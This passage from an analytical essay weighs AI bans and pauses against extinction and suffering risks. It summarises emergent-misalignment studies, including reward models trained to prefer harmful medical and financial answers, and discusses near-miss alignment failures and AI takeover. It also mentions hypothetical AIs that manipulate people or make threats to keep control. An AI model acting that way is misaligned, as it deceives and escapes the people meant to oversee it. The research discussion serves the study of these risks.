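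On this explanation, a model trained on bad advice learns to play the kind of character who would give it. Another explanation is that becoming bad in general fits the training examples better than learning only the narrow habit, for a change of the same size to the model. Soligo and colleagues found this, though they also found that a model can learn the narrow habit alone, according to a summary in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the hostility varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicts which questions will bring it out.

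Puri and Prakash studied reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. They trained each of two good reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The next table shows how the Llama-based model then scored 799 new pairs of answers from eight fields.

| Training | Share of pairs in which it preferred the harmful answer | Average lead of the harmful answer |
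|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −37.1 points |
| Politeness (both answers medically sound) | 10% | −3.0 points |
| Harmful medical advice | 88% | +2.6 points |
| Harmful financial advice | 98% | +3.6 points |

Training of any kind moved the scores closer together, but only training on the harmful examples reversed the preference. The reversed models lost about five points out of 84 on a standard test of reward models, so a developer who relied on the overall score might not notice the reversal.

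This is the closest result in these experiments to SignFlip, though the comparison is an inference and the reversal was incomplete. On broad questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world, the two reversed versions preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of pairs. A preference for harmful answers also may not show up in behaviour. When Puri and Prakash trained an ordinary language model on the same pairs, it favoured the harmful answer about 70% of the time, but none of the 800 answers it wrote to open-ended questions were misaligned.

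Emergent misalignment differs from a near miss because these researchers deliberately taught models to do something bad, whereas Tomasik imagines developers who try to teach an AI good values and almost succeed. The models also behaved more like stock villains than like an AI searching for the worst possible world. Wang and colleagues used only 200 good examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Still, the experiments show that a model can already have the opposite of good behaviour within easy reach, and that training on a narrow subject can bring it out.

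### When good training does not carry over

Training for good behaviour often has narrower effects than developers want. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post about a change in what Anthropic's researchers work on, remarks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result. Partway through a model's training, researchers gave it documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The bad documents made it behave worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the two kinds of document made little difference.

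It is unclear whether this makes near misses more likely. An AI that learned good values only for familiar situations might do something unrelated to human values in unfamiliar ones, which would be a wide miss. It might instead keep a rough version of those values and apply them badly to new kinds of minds, as in MisconfiguredMinds. Both results come from systems far too weak to fill a galaxy, and neither measures how a superintelligence would fail.

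### What a failed restriction could do

Tomasik did not apply his curve to a ban on AI, so this is an inference from it. Competition after a broken ban, or a sudden jump in capability at the end of a pause, could rush a developer into using half-ready alignment methods, and the resulting AI might be near the peak of the curve. In the toy model, if a ban led to AI being built by a developer with a 50% chance of success at each step instead of one with an 80% chance, the probability of a near miss would rise from 16% to 25%, and that of a wide miss from 20% to 50%.

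A developer who used no alignment methods would probably build an AI with goals far from human values. This would nearly eliminate the danger of a near miss, but the AI would very likely kill everyone, and it might still create suffering minds as tools. This case is also unlikely, because even a secret military project would want a system that follows orders. Teaching an AI to follow orders is much less ambitious than teaching it everything people value, so by Yudkowsky's principle it might keep the system further from the worst outcomes, as long as the people giving the orders did not want those outcomes.

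A pause for alignment research could move the world past the point where a near miss is most likely. If it raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 95%, the probability of a near miss would fall from 25% to 5%. But a pause that ended too early could make a near miss more likely. An improvement from 20% to 50% at each step would raise the probability of a near miss from 16% to 25%, even though the probability of a wide miss would fall from 80% to 50%. This is a reason to end a pause when set conditions are met rather than on a fixed date, which could arrive when the methods were good enough to aim an AI at human values but not good enough to get the details right.

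Anyone who broke a pause could also use the alignment research published during it, copying the methods but skipping the slow testing meant to accompany them. Researchers could reduce this danger by first publishing the precautions that take little time or effort. Even a developer in a hurry could have a second team check the sign of a goal, or let the people who rate a model's answers stop its training.

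## How the balance depends on weighing extinction against suffering

A restriction on AI could make extinction less likely but make an outcome worse than extinction more likely. A simple model shows when such a restriction would do more good than harm.

### A simple model

If a good future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, a worse-than-extinction outcome has a value of −k, where k measures how bad that outcome is compared with how good the good future would be. Someone who sets k at 19 would be indifferent between extinction and a gamble with a 95% chance of the good future and a 5% chance of the worse outcome.

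Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of extinction by *a* and raises the chance of the worse outcome by *b*. The chance of a good future then changes by *a* − *b*, and the expected value changes by

*(a − b) − bk = a − b(1 + k)*

The restriction is better on balance when *a* is greater than *b*(1 + k).

If *a* is 10 percentage points and *b* is half a point, the restriction is better when 10 > 0.5(1 + k), that is, when k is below 19. For a person who sets k at 5, the restriction is worth as much as a 7-point rise in the chance of a good future. For a person who sets k at 30, it is as bad as a 5.5-point fall, even though it prevents extinction twenty times as often as it causes something worse.

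The restriction might instead lower the chance of the worse outcome by preventing suffering that a superintelligence would have caused, which would make *b* negative. If *b* is −0.5, the change in value is 10 + 0.5(1 + k), which is positive whatever k is and grows as k rises. The people who most fear suffering would then have the strongest reason to support the restriction. For them, the most important question is whether *b* is positive or negative.

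The invented figures from earlier sections give an example. Halving a 20% chance of a hostile takeover cuts the chance of a takeover that causes vast suffering as a by-product from 2% to 1%, and the chance of a takeover that doesn't from 18% to 9%. If takeovers without vast suffering amount to extinction, *a* is 9 points. A strict ban also has a 4% chance of leading to a permanent authoritarian regime, and one in ten of those regimes is worse than extinction. The ban therefore adds 0.4 points to the chance of the worst outcomes and removes 1 point by making a takeover less likely, so *b* is −0.6 points.

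The remaining regimes would also be a great loss. If they are worth 0.1, each point of probability that moves from the good future to them lowers expected value by 0.9 points. The table includes this loss and varies the share of permanent regimes that are worse than extinction.

| Share of permanent regimes worse than extinction | Net change in the chance of the worst outcomes | When restriction is better |
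|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 points | Whatever k is |
| 25% | None | Whatever k is |
| 30% | +0.2 points | If k is below about 31 |
| 50% | +1 point | If k is below about 6 |

Nobody could estimate that share well enough to tell 25% from 30%. The table also leaves out the chance that a broken ban produces a near miss, which would raise *b*.

Using one value of k for every terrible outcome also simplifies the comparison, because a superintelligence could cause far more suffering than a regime without one. If the worst AI outcomes are a thousand times as bad as the worst regimes, a ban's effect on AI-caused suffering will probably matter much more than its effect on tyranny. That favours a ban that holds but counts heavily against one that ends in a near miss.

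### What different moral views change

A total utilitarian adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering, so k depends on how much of each the two futures contain. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, compares a long happy future with a long miserable one, each with 10 billion people alive at any time for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ years of life. He assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so k equals 1. A 10-point fall in the chance of extinction would then justify a rise of up to 5 points in the chance of the miserable future.

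If people with a suffering-focused view count suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness, k in Pettigrew's example becomes 100 and the limit falls to 0.1 points. They would also value the good future less because of any suffering in it. If it contained 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, a weight above 50 would make it worse than no future, and preventing extinction would no longer count as a gain.

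On the strictest version, happiness adds no value. Even a perfect future is then worth 0, the same as extinction, so *a* drops out of the calculation. Someone who believed this would support a restriction only if it made severe suffering less likely.

One argument for giving suffering priority is that the people who suffer are often not the people who benefit. The philosopher Karl Popper denied that one person's pain could be balanced against someone else's pleasure. A critic of strict priority asks whether it would be sensible to refuse a wonderful life because it included a tenth of a second of torture every ten thousand years. Most people would accept that life, which suggests that happiness can make up for some suffering. But in this example the same person suffers and benefits, so it doesn't address Popper's objection.

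Other people think extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths it involves, and that nothing more is lost if future generations never exist. Many of them also think it would be wrong to create people with miserable lives. Philosophers call this combination of views the asymmetry, and it can make k very large. If a good outcome gives eight billion living people 1,400 years each, it is worth about 10¹³ years of good life. Pettigrew's miserable future contains 10¹⁹ years of bad life, so k is about 900,000.

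People who ignore future generations completely would leave out those later victims too, so k would be much smaller. They would also have to subtract the lives lost during a delay, which can be a reason to keep a pause short.

| Moral view | Value of k | Largest rise in the worst outcome that a 10-point fall in extinction could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering and happiness count equally | 1 | 5 points |
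| Suffering counts 10 times as much | 10 | 0.9 points |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | 100 | 0.1 points |
| Creating happy people doesn't matter, but creating miserable ones does | 900,000 | 0.00001 points |
| Happiness counts for nothing | No limit | None |

These views change the values in the model but not *a* and *b*. Whether a ban would lead to a dictatorship depends on courts, armies and the supply of chips, not on anyone's ethical views. Two people could therefore agree about every forecast and still disagree about a ban, and more evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement.

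Moral views affect which futures belong in which category. Someone with a strict suffering-focused view would call the future with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one worse than extinction. That person would give a higher probability of a worse-than-extinction outcome simply because the category includes more futures. It is therefore unsafe to combine one person's probability with another person's value of k.

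### Tiny chances of enormous suffering

If k is large enough, an extremely unlikely outcome can determine the result. Suppose k were a trillion and a ban raised the chance of some unimaginably terrible future by one in a billion. The expected harm would be about 1,000 on the model's scale, while the benefit of lowering the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points would be only 0.1.

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such results fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it as the view that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatic would therefore choose certain extinction over a tiny risk of a sufficiently terrible future, which most people find absurd.

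However, fanaticism is hard to avoid without creating other problems. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that anyone who rejects it must accept some strange consequences. For example, their ranking of two options might depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which neither option affects. They might also have to be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. If they ignored every risk below one in a million, a disaster just above that threshold could dominate their decision, but they would ignore the same disaster if it were slightly less likely.

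A middle position allows reasonable people to differ in how much weight they give to unlikely outcomes, as long as they avoid the extremes. In the model, they could cap k at, for example, 1,000. A 10-point fall in the probability of extinction would then outweigh any rise in the probability of the worst outcome smaller than about 0.01 points.

Much of the argument about AI does not depend on this dispute. The half-point rise in the worked case is one chance in 200, and people routinely insure against less likely events. When the chance is one in a billion, nobody can estimate a ban's effects precisely enough to know whether the ban would raise or lower it. Anyone can imagine a ban that leads to unending torture, or one that prevents a superintelligence from causing it, and giving both stories enormous weight doesn't help anyone choose between them.

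Pettigrew questions the use of simple averages for another reason. Many people would rather have 30 units of something good for certain than a 50% chance of 100, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. One way to represent this caution is to square the probability of getting at least a given amount. The 50% chance then counts as 25%, and the gamble is worth only 25, less than the certain 30.

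In Pettigrew's model, the long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and the long miserable one has a probability of one in 10 million. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would add, on average, about a billion years of very happy life, while saving 100 young children would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life. But for a donor who squares the probabilities, the happy future gets a weight of only one in 10 billion and the miserable one gets a weight of two in 10 million. Making any long future more likely then appears harmful, and a painless end to humanity appears preferable.

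Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral assumptions that lead to it, and he is undecided himself. One reply is that someone who fears a miserable future could try to prevent it directly, which would not require anyone to die. Another is that today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be, so it is unclear whose attitude to risk should count.

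The same caution makes much less difference in the worked case. Suppose that without the restriction there is a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of a good future. With squared probabilities, the restriction is better if k is below about 16, compared with 19 before. The effect is small because a cautious person also gives extra weight to the chance of extinction. In Pettigrew's example the result reverses because the good future is unlikely.

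### Whether an AI civilisation could replace humanity

Matthew Barnett argues that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species. Supporters of delay often start from Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste". Barnett accepts this argument for an asteroid that would destroy all complex life. But an AI that replaced humanity could build its own civilisation, perhaps one full of conscious beings whose lives went well. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally has no reason in principle to care whether those beings are human.

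Barnett compares this to the way each generation dies and is replaced by the next. He still thinks it would be terrible for AI to kill everyone now alive. But if that is the main objection, the medical benefits that people would lose during a delay count against delaying. He also accepts that a utilitarian could support delay if AIs would not be conscious, or if misaligned AI would cause immense suffering, but he complains that supporters of delay seldom give evidence for such claims.

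In the model, Barnett's argument raises the value of extinction. If an AI civilisation would be worth *e*, preventing a takeover gains only 1 − *e*, and the restriction is better when

*a(1 − e) > b(1 + k)*

With *a* at 10 points, *b* at half a point and *e* at 0, the limit on *k* was 19. The limit falls to 9 if *e* is 0.5 and to 1 if *e* is 0.9.

Critics replied that Barnett had no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. He agreed, but said they had no evidence that it would be less valuable, and that people should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement would not make *e* equal to 1. Someone who thought an AI civilisation equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 would use an average of 0.5, so half the original loss would remain. An average of 1 would require futures better than the best human ones.

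One critic objected that people have to judge the future by their own values, which come from their biology and culture. Future generations will share much of both, so they are likely to care about many of the same things, whereas an AI might care about none of them. Barnett answered that human data and training will shape AIs too. In another post, he argues that even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and have human social and moral concepts. If he is right about their values, a takeover would be less of a loss, but calling them "unaligned" would also be partly misleading.

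Barnett also offers a thought experiment about two futures. In one, everyone now alive lives another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, but a new set of humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first, and he is probably right. This suggests that people don't put preserving the species above everything else. But they may still care about it and choose the first future because it is far better for everyone now alive. A fairer test would give present people the same lives in both cases and change only who came next.

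Assuming that AIs can be conscious also raises the estimated chance of suffering. With the earlier 50% chance that digital minds can suffer, the chance of vast suffering as a by-product of a takeover was 2%. If digital minds can certainly suffer, it is 4%. Halving the risk of a takeover would then lower that chance by 2 percentage points, so even someone who valued a happy AI civilisation as highly as a human one would have a reason to do it. But the people who kept control might create suffering digital minds themselves.

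### Whether human control would mean less suffering

Brian Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would cause less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Magnus Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, cites this figure as evidence against the common assumption that human control would obviously be better. Tomasik's older essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), explains why the odds are so close. He made up scores for each kind of AI, with negative numbers for suffering it might cause and positive numbers for suffering it might prevent.

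| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-controlled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and robots that suffer as they work | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | Not scored |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | Not scored | −100 |
| Sadism | Not scored | −15 |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | Not scored | −3 |
| Unexpected ways to make the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
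| Unexpected ways to reduce suffering | Not scored | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228** |

Human empathy might make experiments less cruel. But human values are complicated, and satisfying them could take a lot of computation, whereas a paperclip needs no further computing once it exists. Tomasik gives the largest score that applies only to humans to simulations they would want to run anyway, such as violent games with conscious characters. He doesn't expect most of these to contain intense suffering, but there could be so many that even a small share would add up.

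Human control is slightly worse on Tomasik's scores, but slightly more likely to be better on his 52% estimate. Changing the score for valued simulations from −100 to −80 would reverse the order of the totals. Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars", and he considers near misses separately from the scores. The numbers are mainly useful for identifying what someone would have to estimate.

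In *My beliefs*, Pablo Stafforini answered an almost identical question without first looking at Tomasik's answer. He gave a 5% chance that human control of AI would lead to less suffering, when Tomasik's figure was 65%. Stafforini expects an uncontrolled AI to cause no suffering, because he doubts its programs could suffer. He thinks human-controlled AI would cause some suffering but much more happiness. His *My beliefs, updated* gives the same 5%, with fairly high confidence.

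Stafforini is therefore more certain than Tomasik that human control would increase suffering, but has less reason to object to it. Tomasik gives 90% of his moral weight to preventing extreme suffering, and Stafforini gives it 1%. If someone persuaded Tomasik that the right figure was 5%, he might want to stop working for human control. Stafforini already accepts that figure and could still favour human control for the sake of the happiness.

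If a pause raised the chance of human control by 10 percentage points, Tomasik's scores would change by only 1.8 units, less than 1% of either total. Preventing superintelligence altogether would avoid most of the suffering in both columns. Someone concerned only with suffering might therefore see little value in a pause that made human control more likely, but great value in a permanent ban.

### What people concerned with suffering say about a pause

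Vinding, who writes about suffering-focused ethics, thinks it "highly uncertain" that any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, whether the aim is to reduce suffering or to serve almost any other impartial values. He thinks most campaigners for a pause are overconfident. He doesn't oppose campaigning for one and says a person could reasonably conclude that it was worthwhile, but he doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce future suffering. He sees more promise in designing AI so that its failures would be less terrible, and in persuading more people to care about suffering risks.

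Vinding also objects to asking people for their "p(doom)", the probability that humanity loses control of AI and dies out, because the question implies that every future under human control is good. He thinks preventing horrific outcomes is about equally urgent whether humans or AI are in control.

A supporter of a moratorium replied that Vinding had not justified this equality, because superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity and could cause suffering on a much larger scale. This is a good argument for preventing superintelligence, but Vinding's comparison also includes people who control a superintelligence and use it badly, and they would be just as powerful. The reply is stronger if a moratorium would keep anyone from obtaining such power for a long time than if it would only delay when someone does.

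The same supporter argued that a moratorium would keep options open. Humanity would survive for the time being, superintelligence could not cause suffering, and people could still prevent human-caused disasters such as factory farming in space. Another argument is that people might use the time to think carefully about their values before doing anything irreversible. Both arguments assume that the moratorium would not lock in a bad regime.

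A critic answered that a pause could give more groups time to catch up with existing research and build data centres. More of them would then be ready to compete at the frontier when the pause ended, and conflict between their AIs could cause vast suffering. The supporter replied that a proper moratorium would make such research taboo, so very few people would do it, and would end only when the world agreed. The critic asked why other countries would not leave, and whether anyone should trust a worldwide consensus to judge suffering risks well. The supporter thought the superpowers could enforce the rules on everyone else, and that an imperfect consensus would still be better than the present.

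The Center on Long-Term Risk has concentrated on other work. In its *2025 Plans*, published that February, it aimed to learn when and how an intervention reliably reduces suffering risk. In its review at the end of that year, it said its research was mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. This work could be useful with or without a pause, particularly if a pause did produce more competitors. It also needs little money by the standards of the AI industry. The Center was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. This gives some support to Vinding's view that extra effort might achieve more on such work than in a campaign for a pause.

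In his 2014 essay, Tomasik advised against lobbying for restrictions on AI research in the short term, because he saw AI developers as the allies that safety advocates most needed and thought that alarming armed forces could start an arms race. He gave a priority of ten out of ten to finding out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, and to making AI that would cause less suffering if it escaped control. He gave ordinary work on controlling AI a four. He also predicted that developers might one day want governments to restrict them, as more than a thousand did in July 2026. Their support for restrictions removes part of his reason for not lobbying, but doesn't address his worry about an arms race.

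Campaigners who want a moratorium mainly to prevent suffering disagree about whether to say so. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* recommends talking about suffering instead of extinction. Regulators could then act on behaviour they can observe, such as an AI making threats or manipulating people's emotions to keep control, instead of arguing about uncertain forecasts. One supporter of the campaign group PauseAI cares more about suffering than extinction but prefers to talk about extinction in public, expecting that to be more persuasive and less likely to backfire. Neither offers evidence about how audiences respond. Watching for threats would miss some cases, because an AI could create suffering minds as workers without threatening anyone.

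In a later essay, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding considers what to do when nobody can tell whether an action will reduce suffering in the long run. He imagines a general who could stop soldiers from torturing people but can't work out the distant consequences, and thinks compassion gives the general a reason to stop them anyway. The same approach would support protecting any AI systems that can already suffer. It is less useful for deciding whether to support a moratorium, since compassionate people could favor one to prevent future suffering or oppose it because it delays cures.

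Supporters and opponents also disagree about how a moratorium should end. A moratorium that lasted until the whole world agreed to lift it would allow fewer new competitors than a short pause, but it might never end. A permanent moratorium would be an existential catastrophe for someone who hopes that humanity will fill the galaxy with happy people, but it could be the best available result for someone who cares only about preventing suffering, as long as the governments enforcing it didn't become cruel.
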